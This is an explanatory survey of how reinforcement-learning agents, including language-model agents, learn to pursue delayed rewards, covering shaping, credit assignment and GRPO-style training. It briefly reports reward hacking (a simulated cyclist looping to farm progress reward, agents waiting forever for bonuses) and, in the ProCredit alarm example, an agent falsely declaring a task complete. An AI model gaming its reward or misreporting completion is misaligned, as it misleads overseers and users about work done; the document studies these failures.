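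A tiny reward nearby can keep an agent from finding a much larger one farther away. In *Exploration by Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the agent starts next to a state that gives 0.001 per step, and a state at the far end of the chain gives 1. Once the agent enters either state, it stays there until the episode ends. In a chain of 100 states, an agent that goes straight to the far end earns roughly a hundred times as much as one that settles for the nearby reward. But the paper estimates that random exploration takes $2^{N-2}$ steps to reach the far end of a chain of $N$ states, which is about $3 \times 10^{29}$ steps for 100 states. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar chain and describes the 0.001 as a "reward trap" that an agent needs a strong incentive to explore to escape.

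Mistakes do less harm in a chain from Devidze's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, because the agent can turn round and walk back. The goal is 20 steps to the right of the start, and a distractor is 15 steps to the left. The agent gets 1 each time it moves right at the goal, where it stays in place, and 0.01 each time it moves left at the distractor. An episode lasts 40 steps, and 5% of moves go the wrong way. Ignoring those slips, an agent that heads for the goal can earn about 20 per episode, and one that heads for the distractor about 0.13. But an agent that walks at random reaches the distractor in about one episode in 60 and the goal in about one in 690, so it usually finds the smaller reward long before the larger one.

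Devidze tested Q-learning and REINFORCE, a method that directly makes actions more likely when high returns follow them. Averaged over 20 runs, each method did best when training added both a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states and a learned reward, which the system adjusted to increase the reward the agent received from the environment. This was true with and without the distractor.

Three methods that used learned extra rewards without the bonus for unfamiliar states could fail or settle on poor policies when the distractor was present. In another task, the agent had to pick up the one correct key out of ten before going to a goal, but it could get a reward of 0.01 at the goal without that key. The same three methods did worse on this task than training with no extra reward. Devidze's explanation is that they can reinforce the behaviour that earned the small reward. A method that learns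 from past success will do this if the small reward is the only one the agent has found so far.

### Exploration bonuses

The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recommends giving the agent frequent signals that do not depend on the task's reward. A common choice is a bonus that shrinks with each visit to a state, such as $\lambda/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ visits.

In the 1-or-2 example, delaying the 1 by one step reduces the agent's return by 0.01 through discounting. With λ = 0.1, the bonus for reaching the next step is larger than this loss for the first 99 visits. Steps the agent has not yet reached still carry the full bonus, so it has a reason to wait longer than before. The agent may find the 2 before the bonus fades, and the original rewards then favour waiting on their own. If λ is too small, the agent goes back to taking the 1 before it finds the 2.

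Devidze also analysed how many steps a simplified agent needs to learn the route along a chain with no distractor and no time limit. With 20 states to the right of the start and 40 to the left, an agent with a visit-count bonus needs 1,240 steps. Adding a learned reward cuts this to at most 62 by improving credit assignment, so that one success improves the agent's choices along the whole route.

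For an agent with neither, Devidze gives a minimum of $2^{19}$, or 524,288 steps. This is too high for the chain described, because the proof includes only one route of each length to the goal, and an agent that can walk back and forth has many. Standard formulas for random walks give about 1,200 steps to reach the goal for the first time and roughly 12,000 to learn the whole route. The bonus therefore makes learning about ten times faster here, rather than hundreds of times. Learning time does grow exponentially when one mistake ends the attempt, as in the 1-or-2 example, or sends the agent back to the start, as in the n-Chain.

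Exploration bonuses can also draw an agent away from the delayed reward. Devidze notes that an agent relying on these bonuses alone may keep exploring after it has found the reward, and that unpredictable noise can hold its attention indefinitely.

### Paying the agent to wait

A more direct approach is to give the agent a small bonus for every step it waits. This can go wrong if the agent has to decide when to stop waiting. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 0.05 per step of waiting, and a reward of 2 becomes available after 20 steps. The agent must act to collect the reward, which ends the episode.

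At γ = 0.99, waiting forever earns bonuses worth 0.05/(1 − 0.99), or 5, while collecting the reward of 2 ends the bonuses. An agent that learns this objective perfectly therefore never collects either reward. It earns zero under the original rewards, less than the impatient agent that takes the reward of 1.

A smaller bonus can work, but only within a narrow range. It must exceed 0.01 to make waiting one more step better than taking the 1, and stay below 0.02 or the agent will keep waiting when it should collect the 2. In general, for a smaller reward $S$ and a larger reward $L$, the bonus must lie between $(1-\gamma)S$ and $(1-\gamma)L$, which is 0.001 to 0.002 at γ = 0.999. A designer therefore needs to know both rewards and the discount factor to choose the bonus.

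Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm saw this kind of failure in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the same reward each time around. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar risk, that bonuses for keeping the bicycle balanced can add up to more than the reward for arriving. Designers of language-model agents face the same problem when they reward intermediate progress.

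### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

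$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because the potential of each intermediate state appears twice, with equal weight and opposite signs, and cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This depends only on where the agent starts, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. In a task that never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded.

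In the 1-or-2 example, a designer might set the potential to 0.1 for each step waited, and to zero once the episode ends. The first wait then earns an extra 0.099. After ten waits, the potential is 1. If the agent then takes the 1, it gains 1 but loses the potential, so its net reward on that step is zero. Its total return is 0.90, the same as without shaping, because the final loss cancels the extra rewards for waiting after discounting.

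Potential-based rewards also remove the incentive to wait forever. If the potential stays at 2 after step 20, each further step gives 0.99 × 2 − 2, or −0.02. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* explains that a direct bonus rewards the agent for being in a good state, while a potential-based reward encourages it to move to a better one. A cyclist who returns to the same place therefore gains nothing from the loop, as long as the potentials are not negative.

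The most informative potential is the value of each state under the best policy. In the original example, where the 2 arrives automatically, this value is 1.64 at the start and rises as the reward approaches. Waiting then gives a shaped reward of 0, while taking the 1 gives 1 − 1.64, or −0.64, so a single step reveals the full long-run loss from giving up. Devidze proves that, in any task, this potential makes the loss from a wrong action the same for an agent that looks one step ahead as for one that looks all the way ahead.

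In practice, designers estimate the potentials, since a designer who already knew these values would have little need for learning. Ng and colleagues describe how to build them from the distance to a goal or from subgoals. A poor estimate doesn't change the best policy, but it may slow learning, for example by giving higher potentials to states near a lure. The guarantee that the best policy stays the same fails if a time limit ends the episode in a state with a non-zero potential, because the leftover term then depends on the agent's final state.

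Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, their proof covers only environments with a particular kind of transition structure. A bonus that does not come from a potential can still be harmless in a task the designer knows well, as a waiting bonus between 0.01 and 0.02 is in the example above.

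### Lengthening the wait gradually

Another approach keeps the rewards the same but starts with a short delay and lengthens it in stages. A sequence of training tasks ordered from easy to hard is called a curriculum. If the reward of 2 arrives after two steps, an agent that chooses at random reaches it in one episode in four. Suppose the agent learns to wait with probability 0.95 at each of those steps, and the designer then adds two more. If the agent chooses at random on the new steps, it reaches the reward in about 23% of episodes. At the tenth stage, when the delay goes from 18 steps to 20, it reaches the reward in about 10% of episodes.

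Going straight from two steps to 20 would cut the success rate to about one in 290,000. Nearly every episode would then end with a late reward of 1, and further training could undo the waiting the agent had already learned. These figures assume that the agent learns about each step separately. A neural network may generalize its waiting to new steps, which would allow larger increases.

Experiments on animals suggest that the way delays are introduced affects whether an animal learns to wait. Mazur and Logue (1978), in *Choice in a "self-control" paradigm*, offered pigeons two seconds of access to grain immediately or six seconds of access after a six-second delay. Four birds that faced this choice from the start almost never chose the larger reward. Four others began with both rewards delayed by six seconds, and the experimenters gradually shortened the delay of the smaller one to zero over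 more than 11,000 trials, leaving the delay of the larger one unchanged. These birds chose the larger reward more often than the first four, but they also had thousands of extra trials, so part of the difference may come from experience with delays in general.

In *A Touchscreen Device for Behavioral Testing in Pigs*, two pigs learned to prefer a button that gave a larger reward. The delay before that reward was then increased suddenly, and after five sessions with delays of up to 20 seconds the pigs almost never chose it, even on trials with no delay. Delays of up to 10 seconds had a similar effect. After the experimenters retrained the preference and used delays of no more than four seconds, one pig tolerated them well and the other still mostly chose the larger reward. Two animals are too few to establish how fast a delay can safely grow.

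A curriculum can also teach an agent the separate skills that waiting requires. *Compositional pretraining improves computational efficiency and matches animal behaviour on complex tasks* trained recurrent neural networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs, on a task previously given to rats. The agent has to decide how long to wait for an offered reward. The best waiting time is longer for larger offers and shorter when other recent rewards have been high. The networks learned more efficiently when they first trained on simpler tasks that used parts of the same computation, and they needed this preparation to adopt strategies like those of the rats. The experiment supports teaching the components first, but it didn't test whether lengthening the delay gradually would have worked as well.

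De Kleijn, Sen and Kachergis (2022) trained virtual agents with a penalty for using energy. When the penalty applied from the start, many agents explored too few actions to learn the task. Introducing it later could help, but de Kleijn and colleagues warn that agents may become too inflexible to adapt if new goals arrive too late.

An easy first stage can also teach the wrong rule. *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics* describes recurrent networks that had to compare the lengths of two cues. One group trained first on a single type of trial, in which they could succeed by responding after any long cue. These networks did no better on the full task than networks with no earlier training, and further training did little to correct this rule.

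## How does an agent learn that an early sacrifice caused a late reward?

An agent that has reached the reward of 2 once still faces the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes this as learning how much an action influences an outcome from limited experience. Influence differs from value. If an agent will earn about 20 points whatever it does next, all its actions have a high value, but none influences the total. Most algorithms estimate and compare values, so they have to carry information about a late reward back to the early action without letting rewards that the action didn't affect obscure it.

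### One step back per pass

Temporal-difference learning does this one step at a time. After each step, the agent adjusts its estimate for the state it has just left:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a newer one that includes the latest reward. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. Q-learning updates an estimate for each action in a similar way, using the value of the best action in the next state.

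The table shows Q-learning's estimates of the value of waiting in the 1-or-2 example, with γ = 0.99. The agent already knows that taking the smaller reward gives 1. Because α = 1, each update completely replaces the old estimate.

| Complete waits so far | At step 0 | At step 10 | At step 18 | At step 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
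| 11 | 0.99 | 1.81 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| 21 | 1.64 | 1.81 | 1.96 | 1.98 |

After the first complete wait, only the estimate for step 20 reflects the reward of 2, and each later complete wait carries it back one step. Until the twenty-first, the estimated value of waiting at step 0 is 0.99, the value of waiting one step and then taking the reward of 1. Taking the 1 immediately therefore still has the higher estimate, and without exploration the agent would never complete the remaining waits. An agent that acts at random reaches the 2 so rarely that, after its first success, it needs about two million more episodes before the estimate at step 0 changes.

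Designers usually set α much lower, because a single outcome may be a fluke. With α = 0.1 and all estimates starting at zero, an agent that always waited would need about 220 episodes before it valued the first wait above 1. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) states that the number of updates grows exponentially with the delay. This chain is an easier case, because the number of episodes grows roughly in proportion to the delay as long as the agent keeps waiting.

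### Learning from whole episodes

An agent can also use whole-episode, or Monte Carlo, learning. After the episode ends, it updates every state it visited with the return that followed. With α = 1, the first complete wait raises the estimate for waiting at step 0 to 1.64, however many steps lie between step 0 and the reward.

But the return includes every later reward, even those the early action did not affect. *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard test of this problem, the key-to-door task. In the version used in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2021), the agent spends 15 steps in a room with a key, but picking up the key gives no reward. It then spends 60 steps in a second room, where each apple it collects gives a reward of 1. In the last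 room, it has up to 10 steps to open a door for a reward of 5, but the door opens only if the agent picked up the key.

Suppose the apple total varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 5, and the agent always opens the door when it has the key. The agent must compare about eight episodes with the key and eight without before the door's 5 points are twice the standard error of the difference in average reward. If the standard deviation is 10, it needs 32 of each. Hung and colleagues show that, for methods that adjust the policy directly from returns, the signal-to-noise ratio is inversely proportional to the variance of the unrelated rewards when that variance is large.

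They also separated the effect of noise from the effect of delay. In their Active Visual Match task, the agent must find a coloured square in a small maze, collect apples for 30 seconds (450 steps), then choose the matching colour from a line-up. When the apples were worth nothing, agents with γ close enough to 1 learned the task. When each episode had the same delay but a random number of apples worth 1 each, an agent with γ = 0.998 eventually began to learn it, but more slowly.

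Key-to-door is a cleaner test of credit assignment than of patience. The agent doesn't have to give up a smaller reward to pick up the key, so the best policy picks it up at any discount factor above zero. An agent that leaves the key behind has failed to learn that the key leads to the later reward.

### Between one step and the whole episode

Several methods combine actual rewards with value estimates. An n-step return adds the next $n$ rewards to a value estimate for everything after them. With $n = 5$ and α = 1, the information in the 1-or-2 example moves back five steps per complete wait and reaches step 0 on the fifth.

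With eligibility traces, the agent doesn't have to choose a single $n$. It keeps a trace for each state, a number that it raises by 1 when it visits the state and then multiplies by $\gamma\lambda$ at every step. The agent uses each temporal-difference error to update every state's value in proportion to its trace. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives one-step learning, and setting it to 1 gives whole-episode learning.

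Generalized advantage estimation uses the same weights to train a policy. The advantage of an action is how much better it turns out than the policy's average from the same state. The method estimates it by adding up the temporal-difference errors $\delta$ that follow:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, both common settings, each step of delay multiplies the weight by 0.9405.

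| Delay in steps | Weight in the return | Direct weight in the advantage | Share that must come through the value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 23% |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 64% |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 99% |

If the value function is accurate, its estimates for the steps in between supply the missing weight, and the advantage is right on average for any λ. Early in training, the value function isn't accurate. In the 1-or-2 example, an agent whose value estimates are all still zero credits the first decision of its first complete wait with 2 × 0.29, or 0.59, but credits taking the 1 with 1. Completing a wait by luck therefore reinforces waiting at step 0 less than taking the 1 reinforces taking it, even though waiting is better by the agent's own objective. Raising λ above about 0.976 reverses this but makes the estimates noisier.

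The delay is longer in the key-to-door task. With the same settings, a reward of 5 at the door adds only 0.07 directly to the advantage of picking up the key 70 steps earlier. The rest of the credit must come from the value function, which has to learn how much the key is worth from returns that also include many rewards for apples.

### Moving the reward to the decision

RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, moves the reward itself to an earlier step. It trains an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to predict an episode's total reward from the part seen so far. The agent's new reward at each step is the change in that prediction:

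$$\tilde{r}_t = \hat{G}(\text{steps } 0 \text{ to } t) - \hat{G}(\text{steps } 0 \text{ to } t-1)$$

If the network predicts a return of 20 points before the agent picks up the key and 25 afterwards, the agent receives 5 points for picking it up. It receives nothing for collecting an apple that the prediction already included. Because each reward is the change from one prediction to the next, the rewards add up to the final prediction. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same as long as the redistributed rewards add up to the original return. In the ideal case, the expected reward after the immediate one is always zero, so the agent can judge an action by averaging the reward that immediately follows it.

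In the 1-or-2 example, the credit RUDDER gives each wait depends heavily on the agent's current behaviour. RUDDER doesn't discount, so a random agent that has already waited $k$ steps can expect a total of $1 + 0.5^{20-k}$. With a perfect predictor, RUDDER therefore gives the agent 0.5 for the last wait, 0.25 for the one before and about 0.000001 for the first. As with the constant lure, early waits are worth little to an agent that will probably give up later, so they gain credit only as the agent learns to make the later waits. Picking up a key is easier to learn because the agent has no chance to undo it during the next sixty steps.

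Arjona-Medina and colleagues explain their idea with the example of a watch repairer who pays for a repair now and learns only after the sale whether it was worthwhile. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, made this an experiment with a 50-step delay. At step 0, the agent sees one of four brands and decides whether to repair the watch. Its later actions have no effect, but random transport damage reduces the final payment. Under the published settings, repairing gains 3.5 on average for two brands and loses 1.5 for the other two, while transport damage has a standard deviation of about 11.

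Over 20 runs, RUDDER needed an average of 3,327 episodes to make 95% of decisions correctly, and Selvakumar's own method needed 1,532. Nineteen of the runs with Selvakumar's method took between 1,196 and 1,221 episodes, and the other took 7,757. The difference between the two methods is statistically significant. Selvakumar's method uses statistical tests to find which parts of the state the agent's actions can change, then compares average returns only at the decisions that change them. The task suits a method that looks for a few isolated decisions, because the state has only five components, the agent sees all of them, and a single choice determines the outcome.

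*RUDDER*'s successors change how the prediction works. One fits a substitute reward to every step so that the rewards add up to the episode's return, another spreads the return evenly over all steps, and a third fits the return from a random selection of steps. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes all three.

### Linking distant events through memory

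In Temporal Value Transport, a different approach by Hung and colleagues, the agent stores a summary of every step in memory and retrieves the relevant ones through attention, which weights stored items by how well they match the current search. When the agent strongly recalls an earlier moment, the algorithm adds the agent's current value estimate to the reward at that moment. Recalling the key while standing at the door would therefore reinforce picking up the key, without passing any value through the apple room.

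The algorithm from Hung and colleagues, who acknowledge that it includes heuristic elements, works only if the agent already recalls the right moment. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that it doesn't guarantee the best policy will stay the same. Raposo and colleagues note that it transports the whole estimated value back to the earlier event, even when that event explains only part of the later reward.

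Their own method, Synthetic Returns, learns how much each earlier state contributes. It predicts the reward at step $t$ as

$$r_t \approx b(s_t) + g(s_t)\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} c(s_k).$$

Here $b$ is the part of the reward that the current state explains, $c$ is the contribution of each earlier state, and $g$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that controls whether the past matters at this moment. Fitting this model to many episodes gives a high $c$ to the state in which the agent picks up the key, because that state distinguishes episodes in which the door gives a reward from those in which it doesn't. The agent then receives $c(s_t)$ as an extra reward as soon as it enters state $s_t$, so it is rewarded for picking up the key long before it reaches the door.

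In the key-to-door task, Raposo and colleagues compared IMPALA, an established deep reinforcement learning agent, with and without synthetic returns, in four runs each. Both versions learned to collect all the apples, but only the version with synthetic returns learned to pick up the key and open the door consistently. Its extra reward spiked at the key and stayed near zero for the rest of the episode.

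Another test used a ball-catching game that withheld all rewards until the end. With 20 balls per episode, the agent with synthetic returns caught every ball after 60 million steps, while plain IMPALA averaged 13 after 200 million. Plain IMPALA did best with γ = 0.99, but the agent with synthetic returns succeeded with γ = 0.9, an effective horizon of 10 steps. An agent with a short horizon can therefore work for a distant reward if training gives it an extra reward early. However, the extra reward may change the objective, because it doesn't shrink with the delay as the original reward does and it lacks the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides.

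On Atari Skiing, where penalties for missed gates arrive only at the end, the agent reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for the previous best agent. Both figures come from the best runs, and Raposo and colleagues report that results varied substantially between runs.

Synthetic returns would probably not help in the 1-or-2 example. If the agent can see that it has reached step 20, the current state already predicts the 2, so $b$ can account for the whole reward and leave no credit for the earlier waits. RUDDER can have the same problem, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues call explaining away. A later state that records the agent's progress can be given the credit instead of the actions that led to it.

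### Asking what would have happened otherwise

Hindsight credit assignment, which Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, estimates how likely each earlier action was given a later outcome, then divides this by the action's ordinary probability. Suppose an agent picks up the key in 10% of episodes and always opens the door when it has the key. The agent has the key in 100% of the episodes with a door reward, so the ratio is 10. Among episodes with any given number of apples, it still has the key in 10%, so the ratio is 1.

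Subtracting 1 from each ratio and multiplying by the reward gives the action's credit. The apples add nothing to this credit. The door reward adds 9 × 5 in a tenth of the episodes, or 4.5 on average. This equals the advantage of picking up the key, which is the average reward of 5 with the key minus the policy's average of 0.5.

The result depends on what counts as the outcome. If the agent's state shows that it is carrying the key, then "collected an apple while carrying the key" also has a ratio of 10, and the noise from the apples returns. According to Selvakumar, a later method called COCOA reduces such false credit by using a description of the rewarding event instead of the full state.

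Counterfactual methods estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently but had the same luck. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict how a recorded episode would change under another action. Given an episode with the key, the model can generate versions without the key but with the same apples. The algorithm subtracts the average return of these versions from the real episode's return, which cancels the luck they share.

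Kim and colleagues tested their counterfactual method on a 43-step version of key-to-door in which the unrelated rewards had random values. After about 2 million steps, it succeeded in 98.2% of episodes, averaged over five runs. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm with no special mechanism for linking distant events, succeeded in 98.1%, although its results varied more between runs. COCOA's results varied much more. The counterfactual method also had an advantage not included in the step count, because Kim and colleagues trained its model beforehand on paired transitions that shared the same random events, from a dataset of about 77,000 transitions.

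A 43-step key-to-door task no longer separates specialized methods from a good standard one. It is about half as long as the version that plain IMPALA failed in 2021, and the rewards differ, so the two results don't measure progress between those years. A second task, called task interleaving, separated the methods better. The agent makes choices in several contexts and learns the outcome of each only when it returns to that context, after other choices and rewards. The counterfactual method succeeded 99.99% of the time. A comparison method that sampled new continuations from the same state succeeded 82% of the time, or 94% when a learned model generated the continuations.

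Kim and colleagues also tried RiverSwim, which does require a sacrifice. The agent can collect a reward of 0.005 at the near end of a row of six states, or swim against a current to earn 1 at the far end. Counterfactual comparisons roughly halved the noise in the updates when the agent's policy was close to the best one, but not at the start of training, and the final return was almost the same as with independent samples. In another task they built, chance decided which action was better, with no luck common to both actions, and the method made the updates about 3.5 times as noisy.

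### Remembering an event and crediting it

The agent at the door may need to remember that it has the key, which is a different ability from learning that picking up the key was worthwhile. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni et al., 2023) defines a length for each. A task's memory length is how far back the agent must look to predict what comes next. Its credit assignment length is how many steps of reward must be added up before the best action comes out ahead. In the 1-or-2 example, if the agent can see the step number, the memory length is 1 and the credit assignment length is 21, because taking the 1 looks better over any shorter stretch.

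Two mazes separate memory from the ability to link an early action to a late reward. In the first, the agent sees at the start which of two exits is correct, walks down a long corridor and has to remember the answer at the end. Every step in the wrong direction brings an immediate penalty, so the task tests memory alone. In the second maze, the information is one step to the left of the start. The agent must first move away from the exits to get it, and that move brings no reward until the last step.

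They compared LSTMs with transformers, the attention-based networks behind current language models, over ten runs. Transformers solved the first maze with corridors of up to 1,500 steps, while LSTMs began to fail at 250. In the second maze, both failed at 250 steps. The transformers had enough memory for the task and reached the far end of the corridor, so neither memory nor exploration explains the failure. The results on Key-to-door were similar. Transformers did better than LSTMs at around 100 steps, but both struggled at 250, and adding layers didn't fix this.

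Hung and colleagues had also found that an agent can remember something over a long delay under settings that don't let it learn that an early action led to a late reward. Their memory agent could match a colour it had seen 30 seconds earlier even with γ = 0.96, an effective horizon of 25 steps. It saw the colour without having to do anything, and the choice that used this memory came just before the reward. When the agent had to look for the colour first, it needed a much higher γ.

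Ni and colleagues' result shows that a longer memory won't by itself teach an agent which early action to repeat. They used small networks modelled on GPT-2 and trained them with ordinary temporal-difference methods, so the result may not hold for larger models or other training methods. Researchers have since used language models to assign credit for later rewards to earlier actions. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a ten-cell key-and-door corridor, which is small enough to calculate every transition probability exactly.

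### When the link between action and reward changes

Credit assignment happens during training. Once training stops, the policy keeps the behaviour it has learned, and none of these methods can correct that behaviour. If the agent continues to learn, the process by which it learned to wait also determines how quickly it stops waiting.

If the 2 disappears, a complete wait ends with nothing. A one-step Q-learning agent with α = 1 still makes two more complete waits. It takes the 1 at step 19 in the third episode, then one step earlier in each later episode. It doesn't take the 1 immediately until the twenty-second episode, because the lower value also spreads back only one step per episode. A whole-episode learner with α = 1 would stop waiting after the first failure, which is an advantage if the 2 has gone for good but a mistake if it only fails to arrive one time in ten.

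Methods that link distant events directly rely on that link staying the same. In the key-to-door experiments above, the key always opened the door. If it stopped doing so, an agent with synthetic returns would still receive the extra reward for picking it up, since $c$ depends only on the early state. The extra reward would fade only as the network learned from new episodes at the door. In Skiing, Raposo and colleagues trained the policy on synthetic returns alone, so no direct reward would have counteracted an outdated estimate.

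RUDDER has a similar weakness when it redistributes predicted rewards, because an outdated network still predicts a reward from a door that no longer opens. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also allow it to redistribute the return the agent actually received, which would at least keep the total correct. Temporal Value Transport depends on the agent recognizing the later event and recalling the right memory, so a door that looks different could prevent the agent from crediting the key, even if the key still opens it. Hindsight ratios depend on how often the agent picked up the key and how often the door then opened, and either can change.

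Kim and colleagues' method always includes the real return and uses its model only for the comparison. If the key became useless, the real episodes would show this immediately, but an outdated model might still predict a worse outcome without the key. The agent would then keep crediting the key with the difference.

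## How are language-model agents trained to work for a distant reward?

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a search query, a line of code or a command to an app. Each action and the environment's response make up one turn. In the usual set-up of 2025 and 2026, the agent makes dozens of tool calls and gets one score at the end. In a typical version, described in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), the attempt ends when the agent signals that it has finished or reaches a turn limit. Automatic tests then check the environment's final state and give 1 for success or 0 for failure. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also uses a turn limit and a final check.

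The reward can be very distant. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, estimates that software-repair tasks from the SWE-bench test take 20 to more than 100 turns. The agent may process 100,000 to 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words) during a task.

Working through all these turns is persistence, which is related to patience but doesn't involve choosing between two rewards. In the 1-or-2 example, the agent has to pass up a reward of 1. An agent repairing software usually has nothing to pass up, because it scores 0 if it stops before the tests pass. Its persistence therefore doesn't show that it would choose a larger payment next year over a smaller one today. Researchers test that preference with separate questions about money.

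### One score for every turn

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train these agents. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt's score $R_i$ with the scores of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes an attempt's actions more likely if its advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean score is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.46, so each success has an advantage of +1.62 and each failure has an advantage of −0.54.

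Every turn in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a successful attempt took 30 turns, all 30 get +1.62, including a search that found nothing. In a failed attempt, every turn gets −0.54, even if only the last one went wrong. This method learns from whole episodes and uses the group's average in place of a value function. It avoids training a second large network, but the agent needs many attempts to separate useful turns from useless ones.

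GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same score, because all the advantages are zero. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, every attempt fails in 43% of groups of eight.

Zhang connects this coarse credit to a failure that Zihan Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 from RAGEN, their system for multi-turn training. When agents received one sparse score per attempt, they collapsed into repetitive, safe behaviour, which Wang's team called the "echo trap". An agent in this state may take many turns without getting closer to finishing. Zhang treats the result as evidence from one set of experiments, not a general law about long tasks.

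### Why a discount favours short attempts

GRPO in this form doesn't discount later rewards, because treating a whole attempt as one action fixes the discount factor γ at 1 (Liu, Sims and colleagues, *GEM*, 2025). According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks for language models use that value. *EPO* (2025), for example, trains agents on household and science tasks with γ = 1 and one final reward that all turns share.

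The choice of γ matters once each turn has its own return. If an attempt succeeds at turn $T$ and earns a final reward of 1, that reward adds $\gamma^{T-t}$ to the return at turn $t$. The table shows three such attempts at one task, with γ = 0.95.

| Length of attempt | Return at the first turn | Average return per turn | Average minus the mean over all 70 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 0.63 | 0.80 | +0.26 |
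| 20 turns | 0.38 | 0.64 | +0.09 |
| 40 turns | 0.14 | 0.44 | −0.11 |

All three attempts solved the task, but the shortest one gets the most credit. If the algorithm compares each turn's return with the group's mean, the actions in the 40-turn attempt become less likely on average. At γ = 1, every return would be 1, so training on this group would not favor any length.

This does no harm if the extra turns are useless. But suppose an agent can finish after 20 turns with a 60% chance of success, or spend ten more turns checking its work and raise the chance to 90%. At γ = 0.95, ten turns of delay multiply the reward's value by 0.60, so checking is worth 0.9 × 0.60, or 0.54, compared with 0.6 for finishing at once. The less reliable attempt therefore has the higher discounted value unless γ is above about 0.96.

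### Credit for progress

Agents can learn from failed attempts if the reward gives credit for partial success. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on SWE-Gym, a set of real programming tasks, using GRPO with groups of four attempts. The untrained model scored 4%. Training with a reward only for passing every test raised the score only to 4.2%, while a reward for the fraction of tests passed raised it to 22%. At a starting score of 4%, at least 85% of groups would contain no complete success, so the all-or-nothing reward gave the model little to learn from. The comparison somewhat favours the partial reward because the scores also measure the share of tests passed.

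Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, also record when the progress happened. During training, they rerun the task's tests after every turn and define progress $\Phi_t$ as the fraction passed, counting only tests that failed at the start. Each turn earns a reward for the change:

$$r_t = c\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

They set $c$ to 0.5 and keep the final reward $R$ of 1 or 0. With γ = 1, the return from turn $t$ onward is the final reward plus the progress still to come:

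$$G_t = R + c\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_{t-1})$$

The algorithm then computes two advantages and adds them. The first compares the attempt's total score with the scores of the rest of the group, as GRPO does. The second is the return at this turn minus the average return over all turns in the group. So a turn that makes progress gets more credit than the next turn, and the difference is exactly the reward it earned.

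Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a request to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and disable two others, labelled Gym and Work. In attempt A, the agent reads the list of alarms and declares the task complete. In attempt B, it changes the time and disables Gym but not Work. In attempt C, it makes all three changes. The GRPO column shows the results of applying the formula above to these attempts.

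| Attempt | GRPO, every turn | Read list | Change time | Disable Gym | Disable Work | Declare completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, failed | −0.58 | −1.44 | – | – | – | −1.44 |
| B, failed | −0.58 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.85 | – | −1.02 |
| C, succeeded | 1.15 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.80 | 1.63 | 1.46 |

GRPO treats A and B alike, although B did two thirds of the work. ProCredit penalizes B less, and within B it penalizes the false claim of completion most. Reading the list makes no progress by itself, but it gets the same credit as the turn after it, so ProCredit doesn't discourage the agent from gathering information first.

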